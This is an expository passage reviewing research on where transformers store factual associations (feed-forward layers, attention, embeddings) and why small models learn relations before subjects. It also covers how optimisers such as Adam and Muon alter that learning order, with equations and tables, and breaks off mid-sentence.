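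In the paper's synthetic task, each sequence has 256 tokens, mostly characters that follow one another as often as they do in Shakespeare. One character is the trigger. For each sequence, the program picks a random target character, and after every trigger it puts either the target or a fixed generic token, with equal probability. The sequence ends with the trigger, and the model has to predict what comes next. The model can store the generic token in its weights because it is the same in every sequence, but it has to copy the target from earlier in the sequence because the target changes each time.

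The researchers trained a two-layer transformer with fixed random embeddings. The trained model gave the generic token a probability of about 0.5, matching the data. When they removed the second feed-forward layer, the model gave the target a probability of about 0.98, so that layer held the association between the trigger and the generic token. The network learned this association first. After about five steps, it predicted the generic token almost every time, and it learned to copy the target only later.

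To explain this order, Chen and colleagues analysed the first gradient step in a simpler network, which has one attention layer, a feed-forward part consisting of a single matrix, orthogonal embeddings, and weights that all start at zero. The feed-forward part receives the embedding of the last token, which is always the trigger, so every example changes the same association in a consistent direction. Attention starts out uniform, so its value matrix (the part of the output-value matrix that the researchers train) receives an average over the whole sequence. With *K* ordinary tokens in the vocabulary, each makes up only about 1/*K* of that average. If the generic token has probability α and both parts take a step of size η, their preferences for the generic token after the step are roughly

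$$\text{feed-forward: }\ \eta\,\alpha\qquad\qquad \text{attention: }\ \frac{\eta\,\alpha}{K}$$

With α = 0.5 and *K* = 65, as in the experiment, a step of size 1 gives 0.5 for the feed-forward part and 0.008 for attention. The attention gradient is also noisy relative to this small signal. The number of examples needed for a reliable step grows with the logarithm of *K* for the feed-forward part, but in proportion to *K* for attention. A second theorem, which assumes unlimited data, shows that once the feed-forward part predicts the generic token, one further step makes attention favour targets that follow a trigger over generic tokens in the same position.

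This argument is about learning speed. Given enough examples and a larger step size, the value matrix can also learn the generic association, and it has to if the network has no feed-forward layers. Chen and colleagues found that such a network stores the association in a small, separable part of the value matrix, which they could remove without harming the copying. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that removing the feed-forward layers reduces capacity more when each fact appears less often.

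### Truncating the feed-forward layers of Pythia

Chen and colleagues then studied Pythia, a family of open language models with public checkpoints from many stages of training. In the version with a billion weights, they replaced selected feed-forward matrices with low-rank approximations, which keep only the strongest directions of each matrix. The table shows how this changed the model's predictions after "Madrid is located in".

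| Next word | Full model | After truncation |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 |

The full model correctly placed Madrid in Spain. It continued with "the north of Spain", and it answered "Spain" directly when the prompt ended with "in the country of". During training, it began to predict "the" after about ten steps and learned the factual answer much later.

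In the Pythia experiment, removing part of the feed-forward layers made the factual answer more likely, so the result doesn't support the claim that these layers store facts. Chen and colleagues classify factual recall as a form of reasoning because it combines a subject and a relation from the context. They reserve the term "distributional association" for predictions that depend only on the last token. The fact about Madrid could be stored in the directions that remained after truncation, in other feed-forward layers or in attention, and the experiment does not show which. The gradient argument doesn't apply directly to facts either, because the feed-forward layer at the last position receives no information about the subject until attention has moved it there.

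Later work supports the division of labour on data where prediction requires more than the last token. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on 100,000 random binary sequences of 100 bits each. Halfway through training, they replaced the sequences with new ones, and by the end the model had forgotten the old set. They then combined the final attention weights with the feed-forward weights from just before the switch. Without further training, this hybrid predicted the old sequences better than chance.

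Some of the information about the old sequences must therefore have been in the old feed-forward weights. The embeddings could hardly have held much of it, since the vocabulary has only two tokens and there are only 100 positions. The attention layer had learned something that also worked on new sequences. A linear classifier could tell 1,000 of them apart with more than 80% accuracy from the attention layer's output, but its accuracy on the feed-forward output levelled off well below 50%. The experiment doesn't show that the feed-forward layer held everything, however, because the hybrid only partly recovered the old sequences and random bits have no subjects or relations.

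### Learning with overlapping embeddings and limited data

Chen and colleagues' theorems and Nichani and colleagues' proofs about training both assume orthogonal embeddings, so they leave out crosstalk. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* drops this assumption and also analyzes training on a finite number of examples.

Its task is simpler than the one with subjects and relations. The program draws *L* random tokens and marks one. The answer depends only on the marked token and comes from a fixed one-to-one table of *N* pairs. The mark is an extra vector that the attention scores can detect. It replaces earlier layers that might have flagged the important token.

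The network has one attention head followed by a feed-forward layer. The embeddings and the first feed-forward matrix stay random, and training changes only the key-query matrix and the second feed-forward matrix. The proof covers three gradient steps:

1. A small step on the feed-forward matrix creates a faint version of the table.
2. A large step on the key-query matrix turns attention towards the mark, because the faint table already makes marked tokens slightly useful.
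3. A large step on the feed-forward matrix stores the table, now that its input consists almost entirely of the marked token.

Long sequences interfere with the second step. Attention starts out uniform, so the marked token contributes only 1/*L* of what the feed-forward layer receives in the first step. The same factor enters again in the gradient of the key-query matrix, so the useful signal shrinks in proportion to 1/*L*². More training examples, more dimensions or a wider feed-forward layer reduce the noise that competes with it. If *n* is the number of examples and the layer is not extremely wide, learning succeeds when

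$$md\gtrsim N\qquad\text{and}\qquad n\,d\sqrt{m}\gtrsim N L^2$$

The first condition is the familiar capacity limit, and the second comes from having to find the marked token. The table shows both for 10,000 pairs with *m* = *d*², omitting constants and logarithms. The network needs at least 10,000 examples in any case, because it has to see every pair.

| Sequence length (*L*) | Training examples (*n*) | Required feed-forward size (*md*) |
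|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

For short sequences, the network can reach the optimal capacity with close to the minimum number of examples. For longer ones, it needs either a much larger feed-forward layer or far more data. The measured growth rates agreed with these predictions. But in a version without a feed-forward layer, the researchers fitted the rates at accuracies of only 10 to 15%, while the theorem is about nearly perfect recall. When they trained that version for 16 passes over the data with Adam, a widely used optimiser, its capacity came close to the optimum even for very long sequences. Part of the disadvantage of longer sequences therefore seems to be limited to early training.

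The result shows that gradient descent can find the combination of an attention filter and a feed-forward memory, even with crosstalk. It doesn't show that training would favor storing facts in the feed-forward layer if they could be stored elsewhere. In this setup, the embeddings are fixed and the key-query matrix only determines which tokens the head reads, so only the feed-forward layer can store the facts.

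### Facts in the embeddings

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* examines what happens when training can also change the embeddings. In its setting, each relation gives every subject a different answer, and all relations share the same *S* possible answers, so the attention-only design's voting scheme would fail.

In the construction, every answer has a code of 6 log₂ *S* numbers, each +1 or −1. Random codes of this length are different enough to tell apart. A subject's embedding has *R* blocks, one for each relation, each containing the code of the subject's answer for that relation. A relation's embedding contains only its block number. Attention adds the two embeddings, and the feed-forward layer then has to erase every block except the one for that relation.

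For each block, the layer computes a penalty *f*, which is 0 if the block matches the relation and at least 2 otherwise. It then replaces every entry *v* in the block with

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(v-f)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-v-f)$$

If *f* = 0, the result is *v* itself. If *f* is 2 or more, both terms are zero, because *v* is always between −1 and 1. Adding up the blocks leaves only the code of the correct answer. The feed-forward layer contains nothing specific to any particular subject.

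The theorem states that this works with an embedding dimension of *d* = 6*R* log₂ *S* + 1 and a feed-forward width proportional to *R* log *S*. Doubling the number of subjects adds only 6*R* dimensions. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, *d* is 1,153.

This is consistent with the counting bounds, even though the number of facts doubles while the feed-forward layer hardly grows, because the embeddings can hold the facts. The logarithm describes the length of a single embedding, and every subject has its own. In the example, the 65,536 facts contain about 690,000 bits of information. The embedding table has 4,096 rows of 1,152 entries, each ±1, so it can hold 4.7 million bits, nearly seven times as many as the facts require. The earlier bound covers only the other weights, which don't have to contain the facts if training writes them into the embeddings.

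A further theorem in the same work puts both kinds of storage into one inequality. It concerns questions that chain several relations together, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of *x*?", for a network that answers without writing down intermediate steps. If each embedding holds *B*ₑ bits and the attention and feed-forward weights together hold *W* bits, then

$$W+(S+R)\,B_e\;\ge\;(R-1)\,S\,\log_2\frac{S}{e}$$

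The other weights must hold whatever the embeddings don't, so the geometric design uses about as many parameters in total as a conventional memory. It needs less computation, though, because for each token a network reads only one row of the embedding table but uses all its feed-forward weights.

### Resetting the embeddings of a trained network

The researchers trained one-layer networks on 4,096 subjects to test whether gradient descent finds a similar solution. With 16 relations, the networks learned every fact once *d* reached 128, far below the construction's 1,153. At *d* = 128, the feed-forward layer has about 131,000 weights, so each weight would have to store more than 5 bits for the layer to hold all the facts. That is more than any of the capacity measurements in trained models.

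Control networks with frozen random input embeddings needed *d* = 512 for the same facts. When the researchers varied the number of subjects, *S*, with the number of relations fixed at eight, the required *d* grew with the logarithm of *S* for trainable embeddings. For frozen ones, it grew roughly in proportion to *S* if the feed-forward width stayed at 64, and to √*S* if the width was 4*d*. The condition *md* ≳ *SR* gives the same two rates, so the frozen networks behaved like ordinary associative memories.

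Better capacity alone does not show what the trained feed-forward layer does. To test this, the researchers changed the facts without changing the layer:

1. For each relation, they fitted a linear map that recovers a subject's answer from its embedding. In trained networks with enough capacity, these maps worked almost perfectly even for subjects they had not used in the fitting.
2. They froze the network and drew a completely new random set of facts.
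3. They calculated new subject embeddings from which the same linear maps would recover the new answers.
4. They tested the network on the new facts without any training.

The networks correctly answered a substantial share of the questions about the new facts. Their accuracy would have been at chance if the feed-forward layer had stored pairs of subjects and answers. The same procedure gave near-chance results in the networks with frozen embeddings. This is strong evidence that in these small networks the embeddings store the facts and the feed-forward layer works as a general selector.

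The errors of networks that are too small support the same conclusion. With 16 relations and *d* = 48, a network with trainable embeddings had an accuracy of 59%, and in 84% of its errors it gave the right subject's answer to a different relation, compared with 0.37% expected if errors were random. For a network with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy, the figure was 39% of errors, so both kinds of storage show the pattern, but to different degrees.

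The design applies most directly when every subject is a single token. Real names usually span several tokens, as do the names in the synthetic biographies, so no person in those biographies has their own embedding that could store a birthplace. The model must first combine the name's tokens, then retrieve the facts from weights later in the network.

Measurements on five pretrained language models are consistent with this. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the answer from the vector at the subject's last token. For facts about people, the average score (the reciprocal of the correct answer's rank, so 1 is perfect) rose from 0.44 at the input embeddings to 0.69 at the best layer, which was usually in the second half of the network, so something between the input and that layer must supply the additional information. Earlier weights could then hold the facts themselves, while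 the geometric account describes how later layers select an answer from the enriched subject vector. The probes are correlational and don't show whether the model uses the information they recover.

### Which parts of real language models carry facts

The idea that real models store facts in their feed-forward layers goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021), who in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* interpreted these layers as tables of keys and values. Each row of the first matrix is a key that responds to certain inputs, and the matching column of the second matrix is the value that the layer adds to its output when the key responds.

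In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal interventions to look for where the model stores individual facts. They corrupted the subject in a question so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored its original internal vectors in one place at a time. Restoring the output of middle feed-forward layers had an especially large effect. They could also make the model give a new answer by changing weights in such layers. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) finds a similar pattern in models that process speech, with the largest effect in the middle feed-forward layers and a smaller, more widespread effect in attention.

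Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) added the movement of information between tokens. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, summarise the resulting account in three stages:

1. Early attention layers combine the parts of a name at its last token.
2. Mainly early feed-forward layers then add facts about the subject to the vector at that token.
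3. Attention at the end of the question extracts the fact that the relation asks for.

*MLPs are Hebbians* treats probing and editing work as strong evidence that feed-forward layers store facts, but the question is not settled. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in AI models, presents storage in feed-forward layers and storage in attention as two main hypotheses. According to Hochman and colleagues, other studies have found that deeper attention and feed-forward layers also hold facts when the relation comes after the subject.

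The layers that matter most for recall also differ between model families, and even between models in the Llama family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that blocking the early feed-forward layers greatly reduced correct recall in most GPT models and in Llama 3.1-8B, while in most Qwen models and in Llama 3.2-3B, blocking the early attention layers had this effect instead.

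These results show that recall in some models depends heavily on early attention, but the attention weights may not contain the answers, because early attention also combines the parts of a name. A model that cannot combine "Angela" and "Merkel" cannot look up her mother tongue, wherever that fact is stored. The attention-only networks of Allen-Zhu and Li are better evidence for storage in attention.

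*Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) also studied a transformer without feed-forward layers. The model had to infer a missing token from related tokens in the context, much as "France" and "capital" both point to Paris. Attention combined information from the related tokens, and the value matrix served as the associative memory. The memory's location again follows partly from the architecture, since the network had no feed-forward layer to fill this role instead.

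### What interventions can and cannot show

Removing or blocking a component tests whether the model needs it for an answer, but a component can be necessary without containing the fact. In the geometric network, for example, the facts are in the embeddings, but the network needs its feed-forward layer to select the right answer. A researcher who removed that layer and looked only at the drop in accuracy would wrongly conclude that the layer contained the facts.

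Activating a component has a similar limitation. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) identifies single neurons in early layers that respond to a particular person or thing. Activating such a neuron at a placeholder token can give the model access to facts about that subject, most clearly in Qwen2.5-7B and less reliably in six other models. The experiment doesn't show whether the neuron stores many facts about the subject together or only signals to later layers which subject to look up.

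The opposite error is also possible, because a model may have more than one way to retrieve a fact. Hochman and colleagues searched for the smallest set of layers a model needed to answer questions such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They let the vector for Merkel pass through only some of the layers and, for the skipped layers, substituted vectors from the same question about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need Merkel's vector from the skipped layers.

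In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most answers required several layers, often with gaps between them. For most of the facts tested, at least one other set of layers also worked, usually a longer and deeper one. Disabling one layer may therefore have little effect on recall even if the model normally retrieves the fact there. The method treats each layer as a whole, so it doesn't separate attention from the feed-forward part.

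Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the best places to edit a fact often differ from the places that causal tests identify as important for it. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit can succeed at any step the subject's vector has to pass through, whether or not the original fact is stored there. This is plausible for associative memories, because adding one outer product to a matrix that the vector passes through can map it to a new answer, which outweighs the old one if the coefficient is large enough. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can hold a fact, as the capacity theorems already predict, but not that the layer held the original fact.

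The choice of method can change which neuron appears to be responsible. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) compares a causal intervention with a correlation-based ranking, and the two identify the same neuron in only one of five models.

Tests that move the stored information avoid some of these problems. When Nguyen and colleagues put old feed-forward weights into a model that had forgotten the old sequences, any improvement had to come from those weights. When the geometric study wrote new facts into the embeddings of a frozen network, the correct answers had to come from the embeddings. The two tests located the information in different parts, but the networks also differed in where they could store it. One had two tokens and 100,000 sequences to remember, while the other had a separate trainable embedding for every subject. Both were one-layer networks trained on random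 data. Transplants are harder to interpret in a large model because its layers have adapted to one another, so a transfer could fail just because the new layers cannot use the old ones' output.

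## Why the toy model learns relations before subjects

When a small transformer trains on the task that places a subject and a relation among noise, it first learns which answers go with each relation. Its loss then hardly changes for a long time before it learns the individual facts. During this plateau, the model answers a question about the capital of France with a random country's capital. Nichani and colleagues call this the hallucination stage. A more neutral name is the relation-only stage, because the model uses the relation and ignores the subject. They derived it for a network simple enough that its training equations can be written out.

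### The model and its starting point

The network has one linear attention head (without the softmax), no feed-forward layer, and fixed orthogonal embeddings. For a sequence of token vectors $x_1,\dots,x_T$, its output is

$$W_{OV}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{T}x_i x_i^\top\Big)W_{KQ}\,x_T$$

Since the embeddings are orthogonal, no token interferes with any other, and the two matrices reduce to a list of separate numbers. Each token *z* has one read weight $k_z$, which determines how strongly the head attends to it. It also has a write weight $v_{a,z}$ for every answer *a*, which determines how much reading *z* adds to the score of *a*. The score of an answer is a sum over the tokens in the sequence:

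$$\text{score}(a)=\sum_{i=1}^{T}k_{z_i}\,v_{a,z_i}$$

A softmax over the possible answers turns the scores into probabilities. Training minimizes the average loss over all possible sequences using gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps.

All weights start close to zero. Every write weight has the same small positive value $w_0$, and every read weight is $w_0\sqrt{|A|+1}$, where |*A*| is the total number of answers. This start is "balanced" because of a quantity that gradient flow keeps constant for each token:

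$$k_z^2-\sum_a v_{a,z}^2=w_0^2$$

A token's read weight can therefore never fall to zero, and it can become large only if its write weights do too. Theorists of linear networks have long used balanced starts, which *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) traces to an exact solution that Fukumizu published in 1998.

### How read and write weights grow together

Under gradient flow, the weights of a subject or relation *z* change as follows:

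$$\frac{dv_{a,z}}{dt}=k_z\,g_{a,z},\qquad \frac{dk_z}{dt}=\sum_a v_{a,z}\,g_{a,z},\qquad g_{a,z}=p(z)\,\big[p^*(a\mid z)-\bar p(a\mid z)\big]$$

Here *p*(*z*) is the share of training examples that contain *z*, *p*\*(*a* | *z*) is the share of those examples whose answer is *a*, and $\bar p(a\mid z)$ is the average probability the model gives *a* on those examples. So *g* is the model's average error on examples with *z*, multiplied by how often *z* occurs.

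The read weight appears in the equation for the write weights, and the write weights appear in the equation for the read weight. This is the mutual dependence of attention filter and memory, written as equations. Both gradients are tiny at first, but any growth in one weight speeds up the other. The result is exponential growth, at a rate that depends on the token's frequency and on how far its answers differ from an even guess over all answers:

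$$\lambda_z=p(z)\,\big\|p^*(\cdot\mid z)-\tfrac{1}{|A|}\big\|$$

If all facts are equally frequent, each relation occurs in 1/*R* of the examples and each subject in 1/*S*. A relation therefore occurs *S*/*R* times as often as a subject, which is its main advantage. Subjects have a smaller advantage when they have fewer possible answers than relations, because their signal is more concentrated. The table shows both effects for *S* = 16, *R* = 4 and *D* = 8, assuming that the eight answers to each relation are equally common. The times are in units of gradient flow and do not correspond to a particular number of training steps.

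| | One relation | One subject |
|---|---|---|
| Share of examples that contain it | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Answers that go with it | 8 of 32 | 4 of 32 |
| Distance from an even guess | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Growth rate λ | 0.077 | 0.029 |
| Approximate time for the read weight to grow from 0.00001 to 1 | 160 | 420 |

The relation's weights grow about 2.6 times as fast as the subject's. This difference compounds because the weights start very small; it would hardly matter if they started near 1. When the relation's read weight reaches 1, the subject's has risen only from 0.00001 to about 0.0005. A subject affects the scores through the product of a read weight and a write weight, so its influence is still less than one part in a million, and the model behaves as if the subject were another noise token.

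Noise tokens have no such growth. They occur independently of the answer, so the average error on examples that contain a given noise token is close to zero.

In the toy model's equations, learning the relations does not speed up the learning of subjects. Once the model has learned the relations, it spreads its predictions evenly over the eight capitals for a question about capitals, over the eight presidents for a question about presidents, and so on. Averaged over all questions about France, its predictions are still spread evenly over the 32 answers, as they were at the start. The error signal for France is therefore unchanged, and the weights for France keep growing at the same rate. The loss looks flat because this growth has no visible effect until the weights are fairly large.

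### Plateaus in other networks that start near zero

This pattern also occurs outside fact learning. At a saddle point of the loss, the gradient is zero, but moving the weights in some directions would still lower the loss. The toy model has a saddle point where all weights are zero, because each weight's gradient has another weight as a factor. During the relation-only stage, the weights stay for a long time near a second saddle point, where the model has learned the relations but the subject weights are almost zero.

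*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) describes training from small initial weights as movement from one saddle point to the next, although it proves only the first step. Its analysis does not require balanced weights, which suggests that these plateaus do not depend on that assumption. In linear networks more generally, according to *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, training from near-zero weights learns the strongest component of the data first and the others later. In the factual task, the relation is the strongest component when there are many more subjects than relations.

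*Focus and Dilution* (2026) also finds long plateaus followed by abrupt changes in attention training. However, its model has separate query and key matrices, which stay near their starting size throughout the first stage while other weights grow. The factual model combines the key and query matrices into one, so the weights for reading and writing grow together. The order in which parts of a network begin to learn can therefore depend on how the attention head is parameterized.

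### What Nichani and colleagues prove

The convergence theorem guarantees that gradient flow from the balanced start eventually brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the model always leaves the relation-only stage. The theorem doesn't require subjects to outnumber relations, but gives no useful estimate of how long training takes.

The proof relies on the assumption that no answer belongs to two relations. Suppose the model gives some probability to a wrong answer for France's capital. That answer is either not a capital, like the euro, or not an answer to any question about France, like Tokyo. For Tokyo, every example that contains France pushes down the write weight from France to Tokyo, so no other example can cancel the push. Because the read weight for France is never below $w_0$, the push can approach zero only if the probability of Tokyo does too. The gradient eventually becomes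 arbitrarily small, so the probabilities of all wrong answers must shrink with it.

A separate theorem covers sequential learning, under stronger assumptions:

- Every combination of subject and relation is equally frequent.
- There are many more subjects than relations, specifically $S\ge 8R\sqrt{2D}$.
- There are at least $4R\sqrt{2D}\,T$ different noise tokens, where *T* is the sequence length.
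- The starting weights are small enough for the accuracy one wants.

Under these conditions, at some point in training the model's prediction for every possible sequence almost exactly matches the distribution of answers given the relation. Until then, all the weights for subjects and noise tokens stay below $\sqrt{w_0}$. For example, if the weights started at one millionth, this limit would be one thousandth.

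The condition on *S* comes from comparing two growth rates. The proof uses a lower bound of $1/(R\sqrt{2D})$ on the growth rate for relations and an upper bound of 2/*S* on the rate for subjects. If *S* is large enough, then by the time the model has learned the relations, the subject weights have covered at most half the distance from $w_0$ to 1 on a logarithmic scale.

The theorem guarantees only that the model passes through the relation-only prediction at some moment, not that it stays there for any length of time. The constants in the proof are also unrealistic. With four relations and eight equally common answers to each, the proof uses a starting value whose natural logarithm is around −10<sup>19</sup>, compared with −11.5 for a start of 0.00001. The theorem establishes the mechanism, but experiments have to show whether the mechanism also works from an ordinary small start.

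### The loss in a run with 64 facts

Nichani and colleagues trained the linear-attention model with *S* = 16, *R* = 4 and *D* = 8, starting every weight at 0.00001. The loss began at ln 32 = 3.47, the loss from guessing evenly among all 32 answers. It fell to about ln 8 = 2.08, stayed there for a while, and then fell to zero.

They also tracked two partial losses. The relation-only loss counts probability on any answer that fits the relation as correct, so it does not penalize naming Tokyo as the capital of France. The subject-only loss does the same for answers that fit the subject, so it does not penalize answering "the euro" when asked for France's capital. The table gives the values these definitions imply when all answers to a relation are equally common.

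| Point in training | Model's guess | Total loss | Relation-only loss | Subject-only loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Any of 32 answers | 3.47 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| Plateau | Any of 8 answers to the relation | 2.08 | 0 | 2.08 |
| End | The correct answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The subject-only loss has the same value at the start and on the plateau. Learning the relation rules out 24 wrong answers, but it doesn't make the model more likely to give an answer that belongs to the subject. That chance is 4 in 32 at the start and 1 in 8 on the plateau, where the model gets the right answer only by luck.

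If some answers were more common than others, the plateau would be lower than ln *D*, because a model in the relation-only stage can still learn, for instance, that more people in its data were born in Shanghai than in Berlin.

The run falls well outside the theorem's range. With *R* = 4 and *D* = 8, the theorem requires at least 8 × 4 × √16 = 128 subjects, but the run had only 16. The starting weights were also all equal, whereas the balanced start makes each read weight √33, or about 5.7, times as large as a write weight. The relation-only stage still appears because the actual growth rate is 0.077 for relations and only 0.029 for subjects. The proof does not guarantee this gap for 16 subjects, because its upper limit on subject growth is 2/16 = 0.125, which is higher than the actual rate for relations. The theorem's condition is therefore sufficient for the relation-only stage but clearly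 not necessary.

In another run, the researchers put back the softmax and replaced the orthogonal embeddings with fixed random ones. The single attention head again went through a period when the relation-only loss had dropped to zero but the subject-only loss was still far from zero. The stage therefore does not depend on linear attention or on the absence of crosstalk, though this is only one experiment on a very small task, and no theorem covers this setting.

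### Exact learning times when every fact has its own answer

*Muon Learns Facts Better* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long each part of the learning takes, which the sequential-learning theorem leaves open. The paper is mainly about how other optimisers change the result, but this calculation is for plain gradient flow. It uses the same linear-attention model with a stricter dictionary, in which every pair of subject and relation has its own unique answer, so *D* equals *S* and there are *SR* answers in total.

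They also choose a symmetric start, in which all subjects have the same weights and all relations have the same weights. Gradient flow preserves this symmetry, so four numbers are enough to follow the model's predictions:

- $a_S$ and $b_S$ are the write strength and read strength that all subjects share.
- $a_R$ and $b_R$ are the corresponding strengths for relations.

In a question about France's capital, every answer about France gets an extra score of $x_S=a_Sb_S/\sqrt{R}$, and every capital gets an extra $x_R=a_Rb_R/\sqrt{S}$. Paris gets both. The square roots appear because a subject's write strength is spread over *R* answers and a relation's over *S*. The softmax turns sums of scores into products, so the probability of the correct answer splits into two factors:

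$$\hat p(\text{correct})=\frac{e^{x_S}}{S-1+e^{x_S}}\cdot\frac{e^{x_R}}{R-1+e^{x_R}}$$

The left factor is the probability that the answer belongs to the right subject, and the right factor is the probability that it belongs to the right relation. With all strengths near zero, they are 1/*S* and 1/*R*. In the relation-only stage, the right factor is close to 1 while the left one is still near 1/*S*.

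The four strengths obey these equations, in which a dot stands for the rate of change:

$$\dot a_S=\frac{b_S/\sqrt{R}}{S-1+e^{x_S}},\qquad \dot b_S=\frac{S-1}{S}\cdot\frac{a_S/\sqrt{R}}{S-1+e^{x_S}}$$

$$\dot a_R=\frac{b_R/\sqrt{S}}{R-1+e^{x_R}},\qquad \dot b_R=\frac{R-1}{R}\cdot\frac{a_R/\sqrt{S}}{R-1+e^{x_R}}$$

As before, reading and writing drive each other. The equations for subjects contain no relation strengths, and vice versa, so the two systems evolve independently. In this model, the relation-only stage therefore does not prepare the network to learn facts. A network that started with the relations already learned would take just as long to learn the subjects.

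Each system goes through two phases. While $e^{x_S}$ is small compared with *S*, the denominator is nearly constant and the strengths grow exponentially. Once the subject factor passes one half, $e^{x_S}$ dominates the denominator and growth slows down, because the model is already mostly right and the remaining error gives only a weak signal. If δ is the error that one is willing to accept and $a_0$ and $b_0$ are the starting strengths, both between 0 and 1, the time until the subject factor reaches 1 − δ is, apart from constants,

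$$T_S\simeq\sqrt{SR(S-1)}\left[\ln\frac{\sqrt{R}\,\ln(S-1)}{a_0+b_0}+\frac{1/\delta-1}{\ln\big((1/\delta-1)(S-1)\big)}\right]$$

The time for relations, $T_R$, has the same form with *S* and *R* exchanged. The left term in the brackets is the time to escape the small starting strengths, and the right term is the time for the slow finish. For *S* = 64, *R* = 16 and starting strengths of 0.00001, the left term is about 14. The right term is 1.4 for an error of 10% but 11 for an error of 1%. The escape therefore takes most of the time at moderate error, but high accuracy makes the finish much longer. Smaller starting strengths lengthen the escape only logarithmically.

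Up to the logarithms, the learning times are proportional to √(*SR*(*S* − 1)) for subjects and √(*SR*(*R* − 1)) for relations. The table shows these factors for three sizes.

| Subjects (*S*) | Relations (*R*) | Subject factor | Relation factor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 254 | 124 | 2.0 |
| 128 | 16 | 510 | 175 | 2.9 |
| 64 | 32 | 359 | 252 | 1.4 |

In a simulation by Li and colleagues with 64 subjects and 16 relations, learning the subjects also took about twice as long as learning the relations. Doubling the number of subjects doubles the time needed to learn them, but it also makes learning the relations take √2 times as long, so the ratio between the two times grows only by a factor of √2.

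This increase in the relation time is surprising at first, since each relation still occurs in one sixteenth of the examples. It comes from the requirement that every fact has its own answer. With twice as many subjects, "capital" points to twice as many capitals, and the signal for each one is weaker. If the number of possible answers stayed fixed instead, the growth rates from the earlier section on read and write weights would apply, and their ratio is

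$$\frac{\lambda_r}{\lambda_s}=\frac{S}{R}\sqrt{\frac{R-1}{D-1}}$$

In that case, doubling the number of subjects would leave the relation's growth rate unchanged and double the ratio. Real relations include both kinds: more people don't add new cities to a list of birthplaces, but a new country usually adds a new capital. With *D* = *S*, the formula gives roughly √(*S*/*R*), which matches the learning times.

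Li and colleagues solved the four equations numerically for values of *S* and *R* between 4 and 1,024, with a target accuracy of 90%. The ratio grew in proportion to √*S* and fell in proportion to √*R*, as predicted. Because the formulas treat subjects and relations symmetrically, the order reverses when there are more relations than subjects. The model would then learn which answers belong to France before it learns which of them is the capital.

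### What the model leaves out

The equations describe training on the exact average loss, but actual training estimates the gradient from small batches of examples, which adds sampling noise. Li and colleagues tested this case by training the linear-attention head with ordinary stochastic gradient descent for 50,000 steps of 128 sequences each, from a starting point outside the symmetric set. The ratio of learning times scaled with *S* and *R* as before, so sampling noise doesn't remove the effect in this task, at least with the sizes and settings they tried.

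The lack of a feed-forward layer is a more serious restriction. The head has only the voting scheme, whereas a feed-forward layer can store an entry for each combination of subject and relation. Each combination occurs in only 1/(*SR*) of the examples, less often than either the subject or the relation alone, so a model with a feed-forward layer would probably still learn relations first, though neither paper proves this.

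Learned embeddings could change the solution a model finds as well as the timing. In the trained networks of *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, the subject embeddings hold the answers and the feed-forward layer selects the right one. The toy model can't develop this solution because its embeddings are fixed and it has no feed-forward layer. But a learned subject embedding still gets its training signal mainly from examples that contain the subject, which is some reason to expect the same disadvantage for rare subjects.

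In the toy task, every subject is also a single token. When a name spans several tokens, such as "James", "Frida" and "Zhu", adding a separate vote for each can't represent a fact that holds only for the person with all three names. Learning to combine the names may cause a separate delay, and the equations don't include this step.

Both accounts of the learning order assume that all facts are equally frequent. In real text, some subjects occur thousands of times as often as others. The growth rate of a subject's weights is proportional to its frequency, so the model should learn a subject that occurs ten times as often in roughly a tenth of the time. Different subjects would therefore leave the relation-only stage at very different times. The average loss could then decline gradually, with no visible plateau, even though the model goes through the same stage for each subject.

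## How the optimiser changes the order of learning

The gradient-flow results describe plain gradient descent, which developers rarely use to train language models. They usually use Adam or its variant AdamW, and some recent models, such as DeepSeek-V4, were trained with Muon. These optimisers rescale the gradient before each step. In the toy model, the relation-only stage arises because relations have larger gradients than subjects, so rescaling could shorten or remove that stage, or reverse the order in which the model learns relations and subjects.

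Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of its square, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. A weight with a small but steady gradient therefore moves about as fast as one with a large gradient.

Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole. It splits the matrix's averaged gradient into perpendicular directions of different strengths, then takes a step of the same size in each.

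Li and colleagues study both optimisers in the limit of infinitely small steps, where the running averages no longer matter. Let *G* be the gradient of a weight matrix *W*, written as a sum of outer products of perpendicular unit vectors, $G=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^\top$. The strengths $\sigma_i$ are its singular values. Adam then becomes sign flow, which keeps only the sign of each entry of *G*, and Muon becomes spectral flow, which sets every non-zero singular value to 1:

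$$\text{sign flow: }\ \dot W=-\,\mathrm{sign}(G)\qquad\qquad\text{spectral flow: }\ \dot W=-\sum_i u_iv_i^\top$$

### Why Muon gives subjects and relations equal steps

In the toy model where every fact has its own answer, gradient flow changes the output-value matrix in the direction

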